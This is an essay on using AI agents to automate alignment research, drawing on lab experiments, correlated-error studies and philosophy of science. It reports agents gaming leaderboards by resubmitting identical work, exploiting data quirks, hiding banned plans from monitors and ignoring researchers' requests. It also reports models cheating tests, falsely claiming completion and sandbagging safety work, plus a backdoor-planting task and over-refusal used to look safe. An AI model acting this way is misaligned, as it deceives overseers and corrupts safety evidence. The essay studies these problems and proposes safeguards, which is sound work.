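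One small experiment suggests that benchmark scores may not capture some of the benefit of variety. For two failures, power seeking and sycophancy, the researchers let agents test a method only if an AI judge found it surprising enough. The resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. The Petri audits, which the agents were not trying to pass, showed differences that the leaderboard did not: the unusual method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the unusual method for sycophancy was less safe.

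The uniform groups that Dunbar described kept adjusting the experiment when they ran into trouble. This worked well for Anthropic's agents, as one would expect when a team can use a reliable score to check whether each adjustment helped. Dunbar advised mixing backgrounds on projects where the group might have misunderstood what was happening. Anthropic's experiments did not test this advice, because an agent that raised the score for the wrong reason would have received just as much credit.

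Chen and colleagues also tried to measure how much the agents gained from one another. They repeated the sycophancy experiment with parts of the set-up missing and compared the best score from the first 150 methods.

| What the agents had | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Forum, survey and internet | 23.3% |
| Survey and internet, no forum | 17.1% |
| Forum and saved survey, no internet | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

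Each row is a single run, and when the researchers repeated a run with nothing changed, the results varied by more than the differences in the table. The first two rows are therefore weak evidence that agents need colleagues, as Dunbar's scientists did. The third row is another reason for caution, since taking away the internet is unlikely to have made the agents better. Even if the forum reliably helped, the benefit could come from copying successful code, and would not show that agents had changed one another's conclusions.

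### Gaming the score

Agents in both projects sometimes raised their scores without solving the problem. In April, some exploited accidental patterns in the data, and others got correct answers in ways the researchers had not meant to allow. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The researchers closed each loophole they found, but the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was so strict that it would have made the research impractical. The researchers disqualified the results they caught agents producing this way, and concluded that people should test agents' methods on entirely separate data.

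By August, the agents had to finalise a description of each method before seeing its results, and another model checked their code. Afterwards, a monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, and the researchers counted 39 of them (2.4 per cent) as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. The rest mostly involved imitating a benchmark too closely or hiding a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers selected none of them as a final result.

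The true rate may be higher, since the monitor could count only what it detected. The definition of cheating is also narrow: it covers an agent that submits the same method ten times and keeps the best score, but not one that submits ten trivial variations and benefits from luck in much the same way. Rerunning an experiment to check a result, as Dunbar's biologists did, is good practice. The agents' reruns would have been equally useful if the leaderboard had shown the average score of all attempts instead of the highest.

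### Aligning larger models

The models in the main August experiments were tiny by current standards, so Chen and colleagues also tried larger ones. Twelve agents spent a week on an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. They worked on ten failures at once and used Petri audits to score their methods. Both models improved on all ten. A method that closes about a fifth of the gap on every failure, for example, gets a combined score of about 20. The best accepted method for the smaller model scored 21.6, while another that was not accepted scored 48.0.

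The researchers rejected the higher-scoring method because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Refusing more often is the easiest way for a model to look safe, so they had added a check for this before the run. Of the 73 methods they rejected for the smaller model, 69 failed the check, and the winning method only just passed it. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a much less helpful model with more than double the score. People had to foresee the problem because the safety score would not have revealed it.

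The experiment closest to the plan for automating alignment used one Claude model to align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score in the Petri audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version.

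The result is impressive for so little data, but it does not mean that the agent reproduced most of Anthropic's alignment work. The agent was trying to raise its score on the same audit that the researchers used to compare the two models. Anthropic's training also has to deal with problems outside the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks. They could also compare the agent's model with one that Anthropic had already aligned by other means, a comparison that would not be available to a developer using agents to align a new model.

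### Three runs that people watched closely

Arcadia Impact's alignment team wanted to know what agents did between scored submissions. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on a task for about 16 hours and submitted roughly 200 pieces of work. A hidden test scored each one, and the agents could see the leaderboard and read one another's submissions.

In the first run, agents had to teach a model made-up associations among items, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could supply the missing items when given only some of them. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. When the team looked more closely, it found that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another was tuning its work directly to the hidden test's scores. A third had decided that the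 differences between top scores were mostly noise, and had submitted more than ten near-copies in the hope that one would score well by luck. These behaviors did little harm to the final result, but the researcher had misread the run. The team suspects that people who already have an impression of a run will ask an AI to search the records for what they expect to find.

In the second run, the agents had to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) that would survive further training. The run succeeded because the team had accidentally made the test so easy that the agents passed it almost immediately. With no more points to gain, the agents devised harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and eventually produced a correct and useful result. When the team repeated the run, the new agents also concluded that the test was too easy and built harder ones.

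The team considers this its best run and thinks the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they could no longer pursue the score. That may be right, but it also helped that whether a backdoor survives training is a fairly clear question, so the agents could tell whether a new test was harder. They might have had more trouble inventing a better test of whether an argument about a future model was sound.

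The third task did require judgement. The agents had to gather evidence and write an article arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting opinions from Claude. AI judges scored the article, and they sometimes gave the same text quite different marks. After about 150 submissions, the article had hardly changed, because the agents had noticed the inconsistency and kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher mark. The team asked them to try new things, changed the scoring and gave them a human researcher's draft to build on, but each time they soon went back to resubmitting.

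The agents ignored three later requests, but those requests conflicted with their original instructions to maximise the score. The team also concedes that it had decided the article's conclusion in advance, which may have suggested to the agents that honest research was not the point. The run is therefore better evidence about a badly designed task than about how agents behave on every task without a clear score.

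When the team reran the third task with a different Claude model, more time and no interventions, the agents again resubmitted identical work. The agents in both runs also chose the same main piece of evidence for the article, though nobody had suggested it. A laboratory head who repeated a project with new staff would expect them to approach it differently. Repeating a run with agents can confirm that a result wasn't due to chance, but may not add much independent judgment.

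The records were hard to read because the agents used more and more private jargon as each run went on, until even the titles of their submissions made little sense to an outsider. Human groups develop jargon too, but a visitor can ask someone what they are doing.

The team's best tool, the check-in, does something similar. It copies an agent's conversation partway through a run and questions the copy while the original carries on working. It asks the copy what its current goal is and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. An AI judge then gives a mark from 0 to 100 for how well the answers and the agent's behaviour match what the researcher wanted, and the team examines the points where the mark drops. One agent that was collecting lucky scores said it would have stopped much earlier if the leaderboard had not rewarded the best attempt.

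Like Dunbar's recordings, check-ins capture the reasoning while the work is under way, and because the team questions a copy, the questions cannot influence the original. But an agent may lie, especially if it is trying to conceal its aims, or may sincerely give an account that has little to do with what drives its behaviour. The AI judge may also misunderstand what the researcher intended. Check-ins are therefore more useful for finding parts of a run that need closer examination than for showing that the rest is sound.

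They also found good work that the researcher had missed. In the repeat of the third task, which the researcher had dismissed, one agent restarted with no memory of the contest and began collecting data from a forum where alignment researchers post. After it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

### Everyday research tasks at OpenAI

Those projects were experiments, whereas OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's daily research, most of which presumably has nothing to do with alignment. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises its figures. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

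Agents may have improved less than these figures suggest, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. If researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of them, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. Performance also depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75 per cent of complex tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

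The 79 per cent figure is striking because noticing that a training run looks wrong might seem to depend on tacit knowledge. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce important ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

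The Rundown AI also reports that Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counted as leading if it completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It therefore can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figures, but both companies are clearly delegating more work to AI.

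There is less evidence about research without a clear target. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tentatively concludes that such work was still challenging for leading agents. Its researchers are known for a particular position in the debate about how fast AI will improve itself, and they recruited some collaborators who disagreed. They plan to use a larger sample and newer models, which is necessary because OpenAI's success rates can double in seven months.

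### Failures without a benchmark

People had already identified all ten of the failures in the August experiments and worked out how to measure them. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no score to improve when a failure is new, or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to test. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier ones, and building a tool to turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Both might speed up the response to a new problem. But the forecasting model would learn from failures that someone had already recognised, and the tool would need someone to find the first examples.

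None of these runs tested whether agents would find unexpected behaviour, though the agents had opportunities to. About three quarters of the August methods used text that the small models had written themselves, so any strange behaviour in that text passed through the agents' programs. An agent that came across a hostile answer while working on sycophancy, much as Betley and colleagues did while studying insecure code, could have posted it to the forum. But the leaderboard ranked only scores, so a report would have taken time and gained the agent nothing.

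Arcadia Impact's second run comes closest to a counterexample. Its agents realised that their test was no longer useful and replaced it, a valuable ability that an agent pursuing only its score would not have shown. But the problem was easy to notice because every good method passed the test. It would be harder to notice with a deception benchmark that a model had learned to recognise, because the benchmark would keep producing believable scores that rose slightly with each attempt.

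frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes a division of labour in which agents take on tasks with a measurable result, while people choose the measures and interpret surprising findings. The post also calls for a broad benchmark of safety research, partly to expose models that deliberately do such work badly. It says that OpenAI has already caught GPT-6 Astra doing so. The proposed division makes good use of what agents did well in Anthropic's experiments. But Dunbar's scientists came across their surprises in the course of doing the experiments themselves. If agents run the experiments, people can interpret only the surprises that the agents notice and report, or that someone finds by reading the records.

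## Arguments and models about errors that researchers share

Agents that try different methods can still make the same mistake if they all rely on one faulty benchmark. Such mistakes are called correlated errors. They tend to occur together because the people or machines making them share training, data, methods or assumptions. The agents in Anthropic's experiments drifted towards the same few methods, so they may also share mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors like these could lead a developer to release a dangerous system even if no agent tried to sabotage the research.

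### How honest research could mislead

The argument runs as follows:

1. Before releasing a new model, a developer needs an overall safety assessment that is both reassuring and calibrated.
2. To produce one, someone must judge what proxies such as honesty tests imply about the new model, and then combine many results into a single estimate. Human judgement is systematically flawed on both tasks.
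3. Agents that learn these tasks from human feedback will learn the flaws too.
4. Reviewers will find agents' errors harder to spot than those of human researchers.
5. In alignment, unlike most sciences, later work may not expose an error before a misaligned system does serious harm.
6. A body of research could therefore survive extensive checking, strongly suggest that the next model is safe, and be wrong.

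Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the fourth premise, under which agents are worse than people. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test could see the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their errors should coincide more often than those of separate people. Agents can also produce more research than anyone has time to read carefully, and they may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow at all.

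Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Human scientists also write to satisfy reviewers, so training on approval worsens an existing problem. More research also creates more chances for results to contradict one another, and reviewers can notice a contradiction without understanding every paper.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models make errors in difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. But developers could count these failures only because they were easy to catch, so the figures are weak evidence of how many errors go unnoticed. As a more direct test, Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team hide errors in a set of papers and another look for them.

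The fifth premise allows for some safe feedback. Researchers can try their methods on weaker models, whose misbehaviour is often obvious because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning. This feedback would be enough if a method that worked on a weaker model always worked on its successor. Researchers can't check that until they have the successor, and by then a mistake may be harmful. The argument therefore shows that a serious error could go unnoticed, but not how likely that is.

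### Ten reassuring studies

Even if every study is correct, researchers can combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Their example has no numbers, but invented ones show how much a shared assumption can matter.

Suppose a developer starts with even odds that the model is scheming. Each study has a 0.9 probability of a reassuring result if the model is not scheming and 0.45 if it is, so each reassuring result halves the odds of scheming. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results bring the odds down to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1 per cent.

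Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model cannot recognise a test, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that it can. If it can, every study has a 0.9 probability of a reassuring result whether or not the model is scheming. After *n* reassuring studies:

odds of scheming = 0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ + 0.1

| Reassuring studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
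|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 9% |

The first few studies are useful in both cases. After that, the chance of scheming stays near 9 per cent however many more the agents carry out. One further study of the same strength that did not depend on the assumption would reduce it to about 5 per cent, a larger reduction than 1,000 further studies of the original kind could achieve. The ten reassuring results also raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10 to 18 per cent, because a model that recognises tests would pass them whether or not it was scheming.

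The final figure depends heavily on the starting odds. A developer who began 90 per cent sure that the model was not scheming would end with a risk of about 1 per cent instead of 9, but this is still about 100 times the risk calculated by treating the studies as independent. The figure also depends on the 10 per cent chance that the assumption is false, which none of the ten studies measured. If that chance were only 1 per cent, a developer who started at even odds would end with a risk of about 1 per cent. Someone has to estimate that chance, and Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is unreliable for this sort of task.

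Real research would be harder to combine because studies share several assumptions, some of which nobody has noticed. The connections between studies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at once. A developer could instead base the assessment on a few important papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them.

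### Dividing researchers between rival ideas

Philosophers of science have studied a related problem, in which a community does badly although each of its members reasons well. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between the phlogiston theory and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. The evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. Soon every rational chemist has switched to his theory. Because the evidence was almost evenly split, the community would have done better to keep some people working on each theory.

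This sometimes happens without anyone planning it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks science was better off for it, even if the geologists were being unreasonable.

Kitcher also works out how to divide a group between two methods of finding a molecule's structure. In one version of the model, the chance that a method succeeds depends on how many researchers, *n*, use it:

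chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 20 researchers, *k* is 0.1, and *p* is 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the other. If all 20 choose the better method, they have a 52 per cent chance of finding the structure. If seven of them switch to the worse method, the group's chance rises to 59 per cent, because the last few people on a crowded method add little. (Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed.)

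Researchers who each pick the more promising method will not divide themselves this way. Kitcher's solution relies on ambition, because a scientist who wants credit for a discovery has a reason to try a method that few others are using. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that slightly weakening two of the model's main assumptions makes it behave quite differently, according to Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*.

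A developer with thousands of agents can divide work among them without appealing to ambition. Kitcher describes the ideal division of labour by imagining a "philosopher-monarch" with complete control over the scientific workforce, and a developer has nearly that much control. But the monarch also knows the true merits of every theory, which no developer does. Kitcher's model also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. If seven of 20 agents disagree with the other 13 about whether a stronger AI model is safe, the developer may be unable to tell which group is right, although the disagreement would at least be a warning.

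### Can scientists share too much?

A community can also abandon a good idea because a few bad results spread too quickly. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example with four medical researchers. They already know how well the old treatment works, so they learn nothing about whether a new one is better by using the old one. Each researcher uses whichever treatment seems more likely to be better.

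The new treatment really is better, but C and D both get slightly discouraging results. They agree that such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The table gives each researcher's estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better.

| Researcher | At first | Treatment used | After hearing both results | Without hearing others' results |
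|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If the researchers share their results, all four estimates fall below 0.5. Nobody uses the new treatment again, so nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If D had not heard about C's result, D would have run another experiment and might have discovered that the treatment worked. The chance that both results are discouraging is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

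To find out whether the same thing happens in larger groups, Zollman ran a computer simulation:

1. Arrange the researchers in a network. In a ring, each hears only from two neighbours. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone else.
2. Give each researcher a random estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better, which it is.
3. Have each one use the treatment that seems better and record how often it works.
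4. Update each estimate by Bayes' rule, using the researcher's own results and those of the neighbours.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until everyone has abandoned the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that it is better.

Zollman repeated this 10,000 times for each network. The ring settled on the better treatment more often than the complete network, but took much longer. In a ring, a run of bad luck discourages only the people nearby, and others keep testing the treatment. Among all possible networks of six researchers, those with fewer links tended to be more reliable.

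*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that this result holds only under narrow conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the new treatment worked 50.1 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. Larger groups also had little to gain from less communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time, in an average of 20 rounds, while the ring always reached it but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

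The ring helps only when there are few researchers, little data and a small difference to detect. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues recommend instead that some researchers keep testing both options, or that the community demand more data before it drops one. Both remedies protect a minority view for a while without hiding evidence from anyone.

Experiments on people don't consistently favour less communication either. Rosenstock and colleagues cite an experiment from 2008 in which less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. But *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes a later experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts in which groups of 16 people searched a hidden landscape for high scores, and the better-connected groups did better.

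When agents can test each idea quickly against a reliable score, as in much of Anthropic's work, they probably gain little from communicating less. Judgements about a much stronger model are closer to Zollman's difficult case because useful evidence is scarce. But his simulation leaves out errors that groups share, which were the problem in the example of the ten studies. In the simulation, every trial of the new treatment gives unbiased evidence, so bad luck averages out if someone keeps testing for long enough. A benchmark that a model recognises can mislead every group in the same direction. Isolated groups that all relied on it could still reach the same wrong conclusion, though more slowly.

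### How often AI models make the same mistakes

A developer who uses one model to check another hopes that they will fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, since people taking an exam also fall for the same tempting answers. But the correlation was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. As models improve, they may therefore become less able to catch one another's mistakes, even if they make fewer of them.

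Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

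The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all be wrong on the same question.

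Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity cannot explain the whole effect, though, because the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on another test, where each question had a fixed answer about which of two responses was better.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three checkers are each wrong on half of all questions, and no two have correlated errors. If all three were independent, they would all be wrong on 12.5 per cent of questions. But the questions could also fall into four equally common types. All three checkers are wrong on one type, and a different checker is the only one wrong on each of the others. The errors of each pair are still uncorrelated, yet all three checkers are wrong on 25 per cent of questions.

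Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas the correlations between pairs of models implied only about 2 per cent. Voting could not have corrected these errors, because none of the models gave the right answer. Seventeen is a small number, and some of the problems might have had faulty answer keys, but the gap also appeared on coding problems.

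Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then:

both accept a false claim = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Lowering each model's acceptance rate to 15 per cent instead reduces that share to 6.8 per cent, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

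Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 openly available models from five families. They used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but both models in a pair still accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims in different-family pairs, compared with 9.8 per cent in same-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

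Agreement between two models also cannot show whether they are both right or both wrong. If a model labels both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" as true, anyone can see the contradiction without knowing which claim is true. But two models that label only the false claim as true look as consistent as two that label only the true one, so telling the pairs apart requires outside evidence.

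All these experiments used short questions with known answers. Agents doing research can also run experiments, which may expose a shared mistake before it reaches a paper. But a safety assessment will include some judgements that no experiment can settle in time. Those are more like the questions put to Kohli's judges, except that there are no known answers to check them against.

### Can research correct itself?

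Carlsmith is more optimistic because much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Companies that want to automate fields such as biology, or to build more capable AI, will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems, so alignment researchers don't need to solve them alone. But Carlsmith acknowledges that the solutions might arrive too late if AI progress is very fast.

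Carlsmith also suggests how empirical research could improve the evaluation of conceptual work. Agents could test ways of breaking a difficult question into easier ones, or study whether a model that behaves well on checkable tasks also behaves well on uncheckable ones. They could also examine models' internals for signs of dishonesty. These methods would only have to help evaluate research at the level of top human experts, which is easier than evaluating the work of a superintelligence.

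This reply is strong when the shared assumption makes testable predictions. In the example of the ten studies, suppose experiments reduced the chance that the model can recognise tests from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The remaining risk of scheming would fall from about 9 per cent to about 1 per cent, even though the ten studies had not changed.

It is weaker where someone must decide whether a result on today's models applies to a more capable one. Carlsmith counts this kind of risk assessment as partly conceptual, and accepts that methods for evaluating conceptual work are hard to test in fields such as philosophy, which lack agreed answers to check those methods against. Even ordinary science has a good record largely because it has had time to correct mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues note that correction works less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. The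 disagreement is largely about how much of a safety assessment will rest on claims that researchers can test before release.

Another reply is that human researchers share biases too. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and include human reviewers among the sources of correlated error. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same questions. But this comparison favours people, because the majority of people defined the correct answers. If most people made the same mistake, as geologists did when they rejected continental drift, Kohli's method would count it as correct.

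So human research isn't a safe standard for judging agents. But agents learn from human writing and approval, so they may repeat the mistakes people share and add some of their own. People and agents would check each other best if they tended to make different mistakes. Kohli leaves open whether panels of both would be more independent.

Developers can also make agents differ on purpose. In a study by He and colleagues, groups of 16 agents, all running on one open model, did the landscape search that Mason and Watts had given to people. Each agent chose a point on a grid in each of 15 rounds, saw its own score and those of three neighbours, and tried to earn as much as possible. By default, the agents tended to start near the centre. Adding one sentence that told them to choose their first point at random raised the groups' scores by more than three times the difference between the best and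 worst of eight networks linking the agents. Wen and colleagues also got better results when they gave agents different starting directions.

Variety has helped less when models have to judge whether something is true. Kohli reworded the judges' instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' responses more random, but the panel was still worth about 2.2 votes. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, it was worth only 1.9. Josef Chen found that combining different models of similar quality worked better than combining repeated answers from one model, but on these tasks a combination rarely beat the best single model by much.

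These results are compatible because agents in a search can see each other's scores, while judges on a panel have no score that shows who is right. A search can therefore succeed if one agent finds a good point, even if 15 others guess poorly, but a panel that votes will reach the wrong verdict if most of its members share a mistake. Developers may therefore gain more by varying the evidence than by varying the judges. Two copies of one model, one testing a target model's behaviour and the other examining the target's internals, might share fewer errors than two companies' models running the same benchmark, though none of these experiments tested that.

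## Safeguards for automated alignment research

Developers can protect the parts of research that a score doesn't reward by changing what agents record, who challenges the agents' claims and which decisions people still make. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards on AI agents and use others without having measured their effect. The rest are inferences from studies of human laboratories or proposals that nobody has reported trying.

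| Activity to protect | Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing anomalies | Predictions and beliefs recorded before each run | Tested on agents, without measuring whether conclusions improved |
| | Log of unexplained results | Tested on agents as part of a larger system |
| | Frozen method papers and code checks | In use, effect unmeasured |
| | Agent time not tied to a score | Inferred |
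| Disagreement | Open debate among agents | Tested, often no better than separate answers |
| | Assigned critics and reviewers on different models | Partly tested, limited effect |
| | Experiments designed to refute a claim | Tested, mixed results |
| | Auditors with full records | Tested on agents and eight people |
| | Regular meetings with people | Inferred, with one related test |
| Variety of ideas | Novelty requirement | Tested on two failures, mixed results |
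| | Separate teams that share late | Inferred |
| Human judgement | People choosing measures and interpreting surprises | In use, partly tested |
| | Training for junior researchers | Inferred |
| | Replays of finished projects, short summaries of research | Proposed |

A hypothetical project shows how these safeguards might work together. A developer wants to make a model more honest before releasing it, and has 20 agents spend a week looking for a training method. An AI grader scores the model's answers. The best method raises the model's score from 0.60 to 0.78, but the score of an identical model, which the agents left untrained for comparison, also rises, from 0.60 to 0.68.

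### Keeping anomalies in view

An agent that looked only at the trained model's score would record a success. But if it had written down beforehand that it expected 0.70 to 0.80 for the trained model and 0.58 to 0.62 for the comparison model, the comparison model's actual score would be an unexpected finding that someone had to explain.

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a system that makes agents keep a record of this kind. An agent that proposes a hypothesis must state how probable it is. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check, and it cannot delete earlier entries. A hypothesis counts as supported at 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below. They tested the system on three questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours. In three runs without it, an ordinary planning agent spent 83 per cent of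 its research steps on tests and never explicitly revised a belief. Agents that used the system revised their beliefs regularly, but the system required them to. The questions had no known answers, so it is unclear whether these agents' conclusions were any better.

No hypothesis in which the agents' initial confidence was above 0.7 was refuted. The agents may have been confident only when they had good reason, or they may have tested the hypotheses they favoured too weakly. Developers could find out which by having a different agent choose the tests and counting the failures over many projects. If the agents' confidence is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 predictions they rate at 80 per cent should fail.

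A log of conflicts and open questions has stronger support. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to work out hidden laws, such as an altered law of gravity, by running simulated experiments. The system marks each past experiment as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each hypothesis, and points out what remains unexplained. The agent sees a summary as it works and the full record before it submits its answer. With a small Gemini model, the share of physical laws the agent recovered rose from 47 to 61 per cent. The share of runs in which it recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent. The share in which it explored too few possibilities fell only from 16.9 to 14.8 per cent, or about five runs in 243, which could easily be chance. The system also made the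 agent compare several hypotheses before choosing one, so the improvement can't be attributed to the log alone.

The log could fill up quickly in a large project. If agents try 150 methods and predict five scores for each, and half the predictions fail as they did in Dunbar's laboratories, the log will have 375 entries. One filter, based on the biologists' practice, is to repeat the experiment and keep the results that recur. Another, based on Baker's warning about controls, is to start with surprises in the comparison model.

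Someone then has to investigate, and an agent that gains nothing by investigating probably won't. A developer could reserve a tenth of the agents' time for unexplained results and not count that work on the leaderboard. Wen and colleagues' project cost $18,000, so a tenth of it would be $1,800. The case for this policy is inferred from human laboratories and from the Arcadia Impact run in which agents built better tests once they had no more points to gain. The policy could fail if the developer rewarded agents for the number of oddities they reported, because they would then report trivial ones.

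In the honesty project, an agent using its free time finds that the grader was updated midweek and now marks short answers more leniently. The agent regrades everything with the old version. The comparison model scores 0.60 again and the trained model scores 0.70, so training raised the score by 0.10, not 0.18.

### Fixing the method before the result

Recording a plan in advance also stops an agent from choosing its analysis to suit the data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran one experiment in 2,430 ways to test whether language models, like people, shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. The effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative, depending on the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other choices. A researcher could have reported any of these results and defended the method.

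Many human scientists now preregister their studies by publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting could explain this, but scientists who preregister may also study different questions. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), researchers find that preregistration can add stress and make projects longer, but recommend it anyway. The added time may be less of a problem for an AI agent, which could write a plan in minutes.

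Anthropic's August experiments included a form of preregistration. For each method, Chen and colleagues required the following steps:

1. The agent writes a short paper with no results. It covers the motivation, at least five earlier works, the training objective, the data and the settings.
2. The system freezes the paper before the agent sees any score, and later posts it word for word beside the result.
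3. A monitor reads the code to check that the method does not use benchmark data or copy a stronger model.
4. A second monitor compares the paper with the code. It rejects the method if the two differ in any important way, or if the paper omits a detail that someone would need to repeat the work.
5. Approval covers only that exact code. If the agent edits it, the evaluator refuses to score the method until the monitors approve it again.

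Chen and colleagues did not run the experiment without these checks, so nobody knows how much they helped. In eight of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by planning to defend a banned technique as a generic one. None of the methods from these eight cases reached the top three on a leaderboard. But the agents and the monitor that checked for banned shortcuts ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they may overlook the same problems.

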